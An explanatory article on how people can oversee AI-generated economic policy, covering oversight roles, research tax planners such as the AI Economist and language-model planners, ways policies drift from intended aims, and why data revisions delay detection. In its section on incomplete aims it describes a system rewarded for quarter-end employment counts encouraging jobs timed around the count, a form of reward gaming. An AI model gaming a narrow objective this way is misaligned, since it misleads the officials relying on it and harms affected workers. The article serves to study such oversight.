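# Human oversight of AI-generated economic policy: when supervisors can detect and reverse departures from intended outcomes

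## What is an AI-generated economic policy, and where can people step in?

An AI-generated economic policy is a tax, spending, monetary or regulatory measure whose content an artificial intelligence (AI) system largely proposed, drafted or chose. It still counts as AI-generated if a finance minister signs it or a parliament votes for it. The definition excludes older automatic policies, such as a pension that rises each year with consumer prices, because people wrote the formula and anyone can work out the result.

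Most of the software discussed here uses machine learning, which means it derives patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that learn from text and produce it. Human oversight of a policy generated by such a system means that people with authority over the policy can notice when it goes wrong and can stop or change it.

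### The basic terms, and a hiring subsidy

In a hypothetical example, a labour ministry pays employers a subsidy when they hire low-paid workers. It has a fixed budget and wants to raise the employment rate among people who could expect only a low wage. Every quarter, an AI system uses the latest figures on jobs and spending to propose the subsidy rate for the next three months.

The *instrument* is what a policy sets directly, here the subsidy rate. The *intended outcome* is the result the instrument should produce, as stated in advance by those with authority. Here it is a higher employment rate for low-paid workers, within the budget. The ministry controls only the instrument. Employers decide whether to hire, and many other factors can affect the outcome.

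A *deviation* is a gap between the intended outcome and what the policy causes. If a recession closes factories and employment falls, the subsidy may still be working as planned. A deviation can also occur while employment rises, if a boom is causing the increase and the subsidy adds nothing.

A *supervisor* is a person or body, such as the minister or a parliamentary committee, with authority to question, change or stop the policy. A *reviewer* checks individual AI recommendations on a supervisor's behalf. In the ministry, this is the official who reads each quarter's proposal. The official may spot a bad proposal but have no power over the aim behind it, and the minister, who has that power, may never read a proposal.

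### How much of the policy comes from the AI

An AI system can supply evidence, recommend a measure, draft a legal text, or set a policy instrument automatically within limits. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) similarly distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and describe these terms as their own working vocabulary.

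By late 2026, policymakers routinely use AI to supply evidence. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model of inflation risks in preparing its decisions since the end of 2022 (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). Germany's central bank has a model called MILA that evaluates the communications of euro area central banks (Cingari, 2026, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*). In Britain, officials reviewing the water sector in 2025 used a government tool called Consult to sort public submissions into themes. According to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in around two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the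 result.

Nobody in these cases asked the software what to do, but that is only a limited safeguard. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that a system that influences which trends and risks a central bank considers relevant also shapes the reasoning that follows, even if humans alone make the final decision. Similarly, a system that only forecast unemployment among low-paid workers could push the subsidy rate up without proposing a rate.

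When an AI system makes a recommendation, a person can accept or refuse it, as with the hiring-subsidy system. Real examples of AI recommending a whole economic policy are scarce, and the nearest are prototypes. Giuseppe Bruno, who leads a generative-AI team at the Bank of Italy, built an "inflation reporter" from four AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps with little human help. One agent fetches inflation figures for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, a second checks them for gaps and outliers, a third looks for trends, and the fourth writes a brief with charts and tables. Bruno describes longer chains of agents that could also write up policy options, but his reporter only describes inflation, and he presents it as support for economists' judgement.

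Legislatures and ministries have begun using AI to support the drafting of laws, mostly in trials. In 2025 New Zealand's law-drafting office, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, tested a system that writes first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause commentary on a bill. Stokel-Walker also describes an Italian parliamentary project that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards, and a plan at the US Department of Transportation to have Google's Gemini draft supporting text for new rules. These tools mostly produce text that accompanies a law. The operative clauses matter more because their wording can have financial effects just as a tax rate can. In Estonia, a flaw in legislation let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month, and a member of the public flagged it using a home-made AI error-finder.

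Under automatic setting, the system changes the policy instrument within limits that people set beforehand. The labour ministry could, for instance, fix a floor and a ceiling for the subsidy and let the system move the rate between them without quarterly approval. Private companies already do this. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's data protection authority, describes how the ride-hailing company Grab lets AI assign drivers to passengers without human approval because it makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. For taxes and interest rates, the known examples come from research, such as the AI Economist, a 2020 program that learned tax rates in a simulated economy. In January 2026, Singapore issued separate guidance for AI agents, which includes limits on the agents' powers and human accountability at critical points, according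 to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026).

Central banks say that AI does not choose their policies. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2025) said in *AI* that the committee which sets US interest rates "is not using AI in developing or setting policy", though staff use it for writing, coding and research. Michele Bullock, governor of Australia's central bank, spoke in *Technology and the Future of Central Banking at the RBA* of AI's potential to transform the analysis behind monetary policy, but said in the same speech that the bank was not using AI "to formulate or set monetary policy or any other policy" (The Star, *Australia's central bank exploring how AI can affect economy, governor says*, 2025). The Bank for International Settlements, an umbrella body for central banks, had already said that AI should not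 replace people in setting interest rates (Reuters, *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says*, 2024).

As of late 2026, Cook's and Bullock's assurances are more than a year old, and each is an institution's account of itself. More recently, Fed Governor Christopher Waller discussed controls on the systems that support the bank's work in *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, noting that operations such as payments take up most of its day. He promised model validation and "human accountability for decisions", as quoted in Reuters' *Fed's Waller says central bank deploying AI tech cautiously* (2026). The assurances also concern the final choice of policy, but AI enters well before that. In *Artificial intelligence*, ECB board member Piero Cipollone (2024) said that staff were increasingly building AI into the analyses that prepare monetary policy decisions, and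 concluded that "humans need to remain firmly in control". Mustacchi responds to that statement by asking what exactly humans should be in control of.

As of late 2026, the publicly known uses of AI in economic policy are mainly gathering and analysing evidence, with some limited drafting. Fully AI-generated policies, in which the software chooses the rate, exist mostly in simulations and prototypes.

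### Where a person can step in

People can step in well before the AI system produces anything, because somebody has to choose the policy's aim. For the hiring subsidy, the minister or parliament writes down the outcome, the budget and any limits on the rate. Employment can rise through many short jobs or through fewer lasting ones, and if the stated aim doesn't specify which of these counts, no reviewer can later say whether the subsidy succeeded.

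Someone must then approve the model, usually after running it on past data and comparing its output with what happened. This test can make a language model look more reliable than it is. Cook cites work by Fed economists who found that these models have look-ahead bias, meaning that information about later events affects their output about an earlier moment. They also found that the models often confuse the first release of an economic figure with later revisions. A system that seems to choose a sensible subsidy rate for a past recession may therefore do so because its training data included how the recession ended. Approval also covers only the version that the ministry tested. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries about outages, sudden changes to a model and the leverage of the company that sells it.

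Once the system is running, the reviewer can accept each recommendation or *override* it, either by refusing it or by substituting another rate. A quarterly rate makes this easier because the reviewer has days or weeks to think. But the new rate has not yet taken effect, so the reviewer has to judge a forecast.

Once the rate is in force, the ministry can monitor employers' claims, subsidy spending and, after some delay, job figures. If the numbers look wrong, a supervisor can pause the subsidy or change the rate mid-quarter, provided the rules allow it.

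Finally, evaluators can review the policy after it has run for a while. They compare the results with the intended outcome and try to work out how much of the change the subsidy caused. Based on their findings, the minister may correct or drop the model, restate the aim, or order a *reversal*, which means undoing the policy and, as far as possible, its effects.

Much of the difficulty of overseeing AI-generated policy arises because supervisors know more at each later stage of this sequence but have less freedom to act. The ministry can easily refuse a proposed rate in advance, but it has little evidence to justify the refusal. A year later it may have good evidence, but employers will already have hired people and spent the money.

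### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of AI oversight describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output that has some effect. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* monitors the system while it runs and steps in when needed. A person *over the loop* sets the aims and reviews overall results.

Sources use "over the loop" and "on the loop" differently, which can cause confusion. PDPC treats them as two names for one supervisory role and compares it to a driver who lets a navigation system plan the route but can change the settings on the way. It calls systems that run with no possibility of human override "out of the loop." DPEX Network's *Part I*, an article on AI oversight, uses "on the loop" for monitoring and "over the loop" for governance of the whole system. This distinction is worth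 keeping for economic policy, because watching this quarter's spending and judging whether the subsidy works at all are different jobs that require different evidence.

The official in the loop at the labour ministry sees one proposal at a time, before it takes effect. The system's designers decide what else the official sees. According to PDPC, an informed decision requires the factors that the system used, along with the value and weight of each. Even with this information, the official does not see a better rate that the system never proposed, or the effect of the present rate on next quarter's hiring. A slow drift over several quarters is also hard to notice if each proposal differs only a little from the last.

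Oversight from this position can also fail when there are too many decisions to review. Approving one rate every three months is manageable, but if the AI system also decided which employers qualified, approvals could run into the thousands. An opinion piece at Singapore Law Watch contrasts an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day, and may really review them, with one who oversees 10,000 and clearly cannot, although both count as humans in the loop on paper.

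On the loop, an analyst at the ministry watches the claims and the rate of spending while the subsidy operates, perhaps with an alarm if the budget is running out too fast. The analyst can see patterns across thousands of employers that no reader of single proposals could find, but only after the policy has begun to act, and only in the data that somebody decided to collect. DPEX Network lists what the role needs, including alerts, logs and predefined stopping conditions, and adds that "a human cannot supervise what they cannot see". Even good monitoring cannot show how many workers the same employers would have hired without the subsidy.

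The minister or the parliamentary committee, over the loop, can ask that last question and commission a study to answer it. They can also ask whether the aim was right in the first place, which is normally outside a reviewer's job. They see the policy broadly, but information reaches them slowly. An annual report on low-paid employment may not show that the rate jumped and fell back within a quarter, or how the jump affected the employers who relied on it.

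For PDPC, the position that suits a given decision depends mainly on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Its guide adds whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible at all, since high-speed financial trading, for example, leaves no time for anyone to approve a trade. A quarterly subsidy leaves plenty of time, so the ministry has no technical reason to choose just one position. It can have an official approve each rate, analysts watch the claims and a committee judge the results, as long as whatever any of them notices reaches someone with the power to act on it.

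## How can an AI-generated policy depart from what was intended?

People in, on and over the loop see different parts of a policy, so the chance that anyone notices a deviation depends partly on where it began. A deviation can begin before the AI system makes its first proposal. Systems that choose tax rates or interest rates have mostly learned by trial and error in a simulated economy. Their designers decided what the systems should aim for and how the simulated people behave, and either decision can be wrong for the real economy.

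### How the AI Economist learns a tax

The AI Economist, developed between 2020 and 2022, was the starting point for much of the later work. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), four simulated workers on a grid gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps, divided into ten tax periods.

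The workers learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. A worker's reward is the change in its utility,

$$u = \frac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - l,$$

where $x$ is the number of coins it holds, $l$ is the total effort it has spent, and $\eta$ is a positive number that determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. At first there are no taxes. Over many runs, the less skilled workers learn to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled one learns to buy materials and build. The researchers did not program this division of labour.

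They then switch on the planner, a second program that acts as the government. At the start of each tax period it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. It can observe their incomes, their belongings and the market, but not their skill or effort. It learns to maximise

$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity}.$$

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled to be 1 when all workers hold the same amount and 0 when one worker holds everything.

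From then on, the planner and the workers learn at the same time. When the planner changes the tax rates, a worker's best course of action may change too, and the worker's adjustment alters the planner's reward. High taxes early in training could keep workers from learning anything useful, so the researchers initially capped the rates at 10% and slowly raised the cap to 100%.

They compared the result with having no taxes, with the US federal income tax rates of 2018, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Under simplifying assumptions, the Saez formula gives the best tax rate on an extra coin of income at income level $z$:

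$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the average weight that the policy's aim gives to people earning at least $z$, and $\alpha(z)$ depends on how incomes are spread around that level. The elasticity, $e(z)$, describes how strongly incomes respond to the tax rate. The best rate is lower when incomes respond more strongly.

The AI Economist scored 16% higher than the second-place Saez formula on the product of equality and productivity. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

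The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. Both the planner and the Saez formula taxed some high incomes at lower rates than some lower ones, so workers could pay less tax by alternating between high and low earnings. Suppose, with invented rates, that the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins in each period and 20% on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in total, while one who earns 200 coins in one period and nothing in the other pays 60. The planner outscored the Saez formula despite this avoidance.

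The researchers then tried one of the learned tax schedules on people recruited online and paid according to how well they did. They simplified the game by removing trade, and lowered the income brackets because people earned less than the simulated workers. On equality times productivity, the schedule did about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. But it beat every alternative on a second measure, the sum of the players' utilities with more weight given to players with fewer coins. The researchers called this encouraging, but wrote that they "do not endorse the particular tax schedule" for the real economy.

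Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, reported a smaller advantage over the Saez formula, 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The advantage may have shrunk partly because the comparison was fairer. In 2020 they had estimated the elasticity from the workers' past incomes, but in 2021 they gave the formula whichever elasticity made it perform best. They again warned that the results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

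### Language models as policymakers

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything that the AI Economist's planner observes with fixed numbers, and the planner's performance did not change. They repeated the test only three times, but the result suggests that a fixed set of tax rates would have done just as well in that simulation. Supervisors might therefore be wrong to assume that a policy responds to economic conditions because the system receives data about them.

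The same researchers then used a language model as the planner. They gave it a description of the setting and a list of past policies with their scores, and asked for the next policy to try. The model needed fewer attempts to find good policies than the other methods in three simulated settings, including one where agents tend to over-harvest a shared resource. The AI Economist did less well. In two of the settings, a much simpler method matched or beat it by mostly repeating the best option so far and occasionally trying another at random.

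*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the workers as well. Each of 100 workers has a written biography and a skill level based on US census data, and decides how many hours to work. The planner, also a language model, reads a summary of incomes and earlier results and can move the tax rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time. It's unclear how the planner compares with the Saez formula, because the paper claims an improvement in its abstract but only similar results in its introduction.

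A language model can also test policies in a simulator before choosing one, as in *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026), where it tested tax policies in a simulated US economy. Simulated output in 2025 was higher than when the language model chose without testing, by 10.29% with an epidemic shock and by 8.89% without one. These gains are weak evidence about real policy unless the simulator is accurate.

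Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, propose to train a language model inside such simulators. They connect a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to six dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. These are systems of equations, familiar from central-bank research, that describe how an economy moves over time as households and firms respond to shocks and policies. At each turn the language model receives the state of the simulated economy and a measure of how economic discussion has changed. It then chooses a policy lever, such as the interest rate, and how far to move it within set limits. The simulator calculates what happens next and a loss,

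$$L = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} w_j\,(y_{h,j}-y_j^{*})^2,$$

where $y_{h,j}$ is the value of target $j$, for example inflation, $h$ periods ahead, $y_j^{*}$ is its desired value, and $w_j$ is its weight. Lowering the loss earns a reward.

So far this is mostly a research plan. The researchers report checking that the simulators respond to shocks and running a small test with policy actions they chose by hand. The tables meant for the trained language model's scores contain only "TBD". The researchers plan to compare the model with doing nothing, random actions and a simple rule, but there is no evidence yet that the training improves policy, even in simulation.

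The designs of these systems show five ways an AI-generated policy could go wrong. The aim may omit something people care about, the simulator may differ from the economy, people may change their behaviour in response, effects may arrive too late for the system to learn from them, and the policy may reflect the model's own preferences.

### An aim that leaves something out

A planner optimizes only what its reward measures. In the AI Economist, effort lowers the workers' utility, but the planner's main objective is calculated only from coins. Suppose two workers hold 60 and 40 coins. Equality is then 0.8, productivity is 100, and the score, their product, is 80. If the workers put in longer hours and end up with 66 and 44 coins, equality stays at 0.8 and the score rises 10% to 88, even if they are exhausted.

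Zheng and colleagues knew that leaving out effort was a choice, and in 2021 they also trained the planner on a measure that includes it. On that measure, the planner's advantage over the Saez formula was about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. With ten workers, training on the two measures also produced different tax schedules. Someone who looked only at the headline score would not know that the best tax depended on whether effort was counted.

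The hiring subsidy has a similar gap if its aim doesn't distinguish short jobs from lasting ones. A system rewarded for the number of low-paid people in work at the end of each quarter could encourage jobs that begin just before the count and end just after it. The system would be working as the ministry specified, so this kind of deviation is hard to blame on a technical fault.

One response is to learn the aim from people instead of writing it down. In the 2022 paper *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues had people play an online investment game in which they decided how much of their money to keep and how much to share for collective benefit. A rule determined how the shared revenue was divided among the players. The researchers used reinforcement learning to design a rule that a majority of players would prefer. This rule reduced the initial differences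 in wealth, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority vote against a rule designed by people.

Using a vote removes the need to put fairness into a formula, but a majority may prefer a rule that treats a minority badly. Players can also judge only what they experienced during the game, whereas a real tax affects people who have no vote and can have consequences years later. A ministry would still have to decide who votes and what information they get, and those choices would help define the policy's aim.

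Karten and colleagues simulated an economy in which workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. They report that voting makes long-run results more stable. But the voters are language models playing characters, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who, according to the character's biography, sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Their votes reflect what the designers wrote and how the language model interprets it, so they can't stand in for the views of real entrepreneurs.

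### A simulator that differs from the economy

Even with the right aim, a system may learn a policy that works only in its simulator. Mi and colleagues compared their simulated households with US survey data. Their forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels. But 24.1% of people in the test sample reported working no hours, while the model predicted this for only 7.0%. A ministry that used the model to design a hiring subsidy would be simulating too few of the people the subsidy is for.

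The model was also much better at predicting how much households consumed or worked than how those amounts changed. The normalised error for consumption was 0.55 for levels and 0.88 for changes, and for hours of work it was 0.52 and 0.94. Policy design depends on predicting the changes, because subsidies are meant to change what people do. The simulator also missed the fall in output in 2020 until the researchers entered the pandemic shock by hand.

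Simulations can be even less accurate when language models play all the people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), a preprint from the company Karela Technologies, describes a simulated tourist district in Nepal with 100 language-model agents. Twenty randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 Nepalese rupees. About 13 simulated days later, they had spent only 3–4% of the money, compared with the 20–50% that the preprint cites for human households. The short period may explain part of the gap, but an AI planner that tested cash payments in this town would probably conclude that they do nothing for local shops.

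It would also learn unrealistic lessons about wages. At the highest level of tourism, tourist arrivals were 12 times higher and business revenue 4.62 times higher than at the lowest, yet wages barely differed. The agents also rarely changed prices. In a real town, a boom of that size would normally put some upward pressure on both wages and prices.

### People who change their behaviour

A simulator that matches past data well may still predict poorly once a new policy is in force. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now called the Lucas critique: people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, their behaviour may change too, and patterns estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

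The hiring subsidy could quickly depart from what was intended. Suppose the AI system has learned from past data that hiring rises when labour becomes cheaper, so it raises the subsidy whenever hiring is weak. Employers who notice the pattern have a reason to postpone hiring until the rate goes up. Hiring then weakens, and the system raises the rate again. Each increase looks sensible given the latest figures, but the ministry pays more for jobs that employers would have created anyway.

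Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers adapt to each new tax. This is an advantage over a model that only extends past patterns. In their simulation, for example, raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, even though neither earned enough to pay it, because the most skilled worker bought fewer materials from them and prices fell. A standard regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula performed best with an elasticity of about 3, largely because the regression missed such interactions.

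But the simulated workers can adapt only in ways that the designers made possible, and they maximise a utility function that the designers chose. They can shift income between tax periods, but they can't move abroad, set up a company or lobby for an exemption. When people played the workers' role, Zheng and colleagues saw them block each other's access to materials and sometimes trap each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers thought that the lack of trading in the human version might partly explain this. The claim to escape the Lucas critique therefore holds inside the simulation, but it applies to a real economy only as far as real people resemble the simulated workers.

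### Effects that arrive too late

Reinforcement learning depends on connecting an action with its result, but economic policies often take a long time to work. Monetary policy, for example, can take months or years to affect the economy. If the reward is calculated before a useful policy's benefits appear, the system may learn to avoid that policy because the reward reflects only its early harms.

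The hand-picked test by Dubey and colleagues shows how this could happen. They simulated a recession and tried cutting interest rates, a standard response. A small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219 and a larger cut raised it to 248, so doing nothing scored better over the short period that the loss covered. The cut might have helped later, but a system trained on these scores could not learn that. The planned reward also immediately penalizes large actions, and the researchers warn that this can trap the system into doing very little.

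They hope to reduce the problem with a training method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains a second network to estimate, at each point, how well things will turn out, so that a later result can affect the reward for an earlier decision. The alternative they plan to test compares the total scores of complete runs and doesn't identify which decision made the difference. PPO did much better in the study they cite, but that study used text-based games, and they have no results for economic policy yet.

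The same difficulty appears when a planner changes policy too often. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, workers needed about 120 time steps to adjust to a new tax. The planner reached only 62–65% of the best possible welfare when it changed rates every 8 or 16 steps, compared with 90% when it changed them every 128 steps. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with the shortest tax years were also much shorter overall, at 310 and 600 steps against 6,000. Still, a planner that changes a tax before people have adjusted evaluates it by their initial reaction rather than their settled behavior.

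Slow effects can also make a simulation misleading. In their simulated town, Regmi and colleagues measured the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth rankings, where 1 means no change in order. It was 0.96 after two weeks, a typical length for such studies, then fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though the last figure comes from a single run. A planner that tested a wealth tax for two weeks would see the distribution hardly change and might blame the tax rather than the short test.

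### Preferences that the model brings with it

The AI Economist starts with no knowledge of economics, so its reward determines which outcomes it favours. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text, and its developers have usually trained it further to give answers people like. It may therefore favour some economic outcomes over others before a ministry gives it instructions.

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured this with a conjoint experiment, a method from opinion research that varies several features of a choice at once to find out how much each matters. He asked GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central bank governor and score a proposed policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each proposal was one of five kinds (fiscal stimulus, monetary policy, trade, taxation or regulation) and came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each with two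 possible values. This made 640 scenarios, and he ran each one 100 times.

| Forecast | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model leans to the left on economic policy. The size of each effect depends on the values he chose, so the ranking of effects deserves some caution. "Higher" growth meant an extra 2 percentage points and "lower" growth an extra 0.5, so both forecasts were good news. Higher inflation meant 5% instead of about 2%. Growth might have mattered much more if one of the forecasts had been for falling output.

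When the model played a central bank governor, higher unemployment lowered its score by 17.5 points and higher inflation lowered it by 12.9. Many central banks have price stability as their main legal aim. If one of them used such a model without specifying how to weigh unemployment against inflation, the recommendations could reflect a different aim from the one in the bank's mandate.

Chupilkin repeated the fiscal stimulus scenario with four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect on the score in all four, but the size of the effect varied widely. It lowered the score by about 12 points for Claude Haiku and about 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A ministry that switched from one to the other could get a different recommendation from the same forecasts. These models are old by late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

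Other evidence also supports this, though less clearly. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chat models' policy recommendations for the United States were mostly left-leaning. The lean was generally milder in base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and this suggests that the extra training adds to the lean. However, the study used GPT-4o mini to judge what counted as left-leaning, and Chupilkin found that this model has preferences of its own. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including one that confirmed the lean but found it smaller than first reported, and another in which models leaned left or right depending on the topic.

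### What shows in a proposal, and what shows only in use

A reviewer can find an incomplete aim before the policy takes effect if the proposal states the objective. For example, a reviewer can see without any data that an objective of equality times productivity leaves out effort. A minister who saw only the tax rates would have little chance of working out their aim, since Zheng and colleagues say they cannot give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules their own planner learned.

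A language model's preferences also exist before anyone uses it, but a single proposal doesn't reveal them. If the model gives a stimulus package 53 out of 100, the score looks like a judgement about the package and doesn't show how much the unemployment forecast affected it. Chupilkin could see that effect only because he varied the forecasts systematically and asked the model thousands of times. A ministry could run a similar test as part of an audit.

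Comparing a simulator with past data can expose some of its errors in advance, such as the missing non-workers. But past data can't show how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried, and Mi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no observed results to check such simulations against.

Changes in behaviour and delayed effects appear only once the policy is in use. The official who reads the quarterly subsidy proposal can ask whether employers might delay hiring to get a higher rate, but can't tell from the proposal whether they will. The first sign would be a dip in hiring before each expected increase, and officials would need several quarters of data to distinguish that pattern from chance.

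## How soon can supervisors tell that a policy is off course?

A dip in hiring before a rise in the subsidy could mean that employers are waiting for the better rate, or it could be chance. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a deviation until a supervisor can distinguish it from chance. It depends largely on how big the deviation is compared with other movements in the figures. If a policy halved employment in a town, supervisors would know within weeks. A shortfall of half a percentage point is much harder to detect, because the employment rate can easily move that much for other reasons.

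Supervisors can raise an alarm over a policy that is working, or they can miss a real deviation. If they demand stronger evidence, they will raise fewer false alarms but wait longer. With economic policy the wait tends to be long because effects arrive late, statisticians revise the official figures, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

### Effects that take years to appear

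Economists have studied the lag between a policy change and its effects most thoroughly for interest rates. In *Monetary policy transmission* (2025), Bobasu, Ciccarelli and Notarpietro compare the models that European central banks use with hundreds of published estimates. The median estimate is that an unexpected rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the policy rate has its largest effect on output, a fall of 0.15%, after about two years. The full effect on the price level, a fall of 0.11%, takes about four years.

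Even these small effects are probably exaggerated, because researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results. When Bobasu and colleagues correct for this, their summary gives an average peak effect on output of 0.14%, down from 0.25%, but a later chapter puts the corrected peak at no more than 0.03%. If the lower figure is right, a supervisor has almost no chance of detecting the effect of a single rate change in one economy's data.

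The size of the effect also changes over time. According to the ECB, the rate increases of July 2022 to September 2023 reduced inflation while causing a relatively small contraction in economic activity. A supervisor who expected an effect of average historical size might have suspected that the policy was off course when the economy was responding differently from before.

A hiring subsidy would probably work faster than a change in interest rates, but employers still need time to hear about it and fill jobs. The ministry therefore has to state the path it expects employment to follow as well as the final result. If it expects no change in the first two quarters, a flat employment rate in those quarters is not evidence of failure.

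### Figures that change after publication

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes three successive estimates of each quarter's growth. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) shows that the estimated annual rate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4% to 0.7% and then to 0.5%. For the following quarter, BEA (2026) raised its estimate by half a percentage point to 2.1%. The bureau also measures the economy by adding up incomes instead of spending, which in principle should give the same answer. By that measure, growth in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.6%.

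Revising a quarter's annualized growth rate from 1.4% to 0.5% lowers the estimate of that quarter's output by about 0.2%. A quarter-point rise in interest rates is supposed to reduce output by at most 0.15%, so the revision to one quarter's figure can be larger than the effect a supervisor is looking for.

Employment figures take longer to settle. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of jobs from a survey of employers, and once a year it adjusts the estimate to match tax records that nearly all employers file. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) put the adjustment for March of that year at minus 911,000 jobs. In February 2026, eleven months after the month in question, BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final adjustment at minus 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. Adjustments over the previous ten years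 averaged 0.2% in either direction. The preliminary adjustment for March 2026 is much smaller, at minus 79,000 jobs according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), but the final figure is not due until February 2027.

If 60% of low-paid workers have jobs, a 0.5% correction to the number of jobs moves their employment rate by 0.3 percentage points. The correction could easily be larger for this group than for the whole workforce, since BLS notes that many individual industries have larger percentage revisions than the total.

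Revisions matter even more when a policy responds directly to the latest figures. The best-known study of this is *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* by Orphanides (2001), who used the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for setting the US interest rate:

$$R = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y.$$

Here $R$ is the recommended rate, $\pi$ is inflation over the past four quarters, and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3% and output 1% below that level, the rule gives a rate of 5%.

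In the 1997 working paper of the same title, Orphanides calculated the rule's rate for each quarter from 1987 to 1992, first with the forecasts Federal Reserve staff had at the time and then with data as revised by late 1994. The difference between the two rates had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost 2 points in one quarter. By comparison, the quarterly change in the actual interest rate had a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Much of the difference came from the output gap, which averaged −1.25% as estimated at the time and −0.23% after revision.

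Waiting a year wouldn't have helped much. Four quarters later, the rule's rate for a given quarter differed from the original rate by as much as 1.7 percentage points, and the estimates of the output gap were still changing.

Revised data can also mislead a supervisor who reviews past decisions. In 1992 the actual interest rate was lower than the rule's rate on revised data, and some observers explained that the Fed was holding it down to help a weak economy. Orphanides found that on the data available in 1992, the actual rate was higher than the rule's, because the recovery looked much worse at the time. The committee that dates US recessions didn't announce until December 1992 that the last one had ended in March 1991. A ministry that judged an AI system's past proposals by today's figures could make the same mistake and blame the system for ignoring information that nobody had.

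This was one rule over six years, but later work suggests that the output gap is still hard to measure. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* reports that revisions to the Fed's estimates are still as large as the gap itself. *The Output Gap* (Kumar, 2026) compares eight common methods and finds that their average estimates differ by nearly four percentage points, enough to change the Taylor rule's interest rate by nearly two points. Some of the methods give similar results before and after revision, but that doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

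### The missing comparison

Even perfect data wouldn't show how many low-paid workers would have had jobs without the subsidy. Someone has to estimate that number, usually with a model.

When central banks review their own decisions, they estimate what would have happened under a different policy. The Dutch central bank, DNB, concludes that euro area inflation would probably have been significantly higher for longer if the ECB, once it began raising rates in 2022, had kept to its usual quarter of a percentage point per meeting. Nobody can check this directly, because the slower path never happened. A ministry assessing an AI-designed subsidy would also need to estimate what employment would have been without it. If the ministry uses the AI system's own simulator for this, any error in the simulator affects both the policy and the assessment of it.

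### Six years to notice half a point

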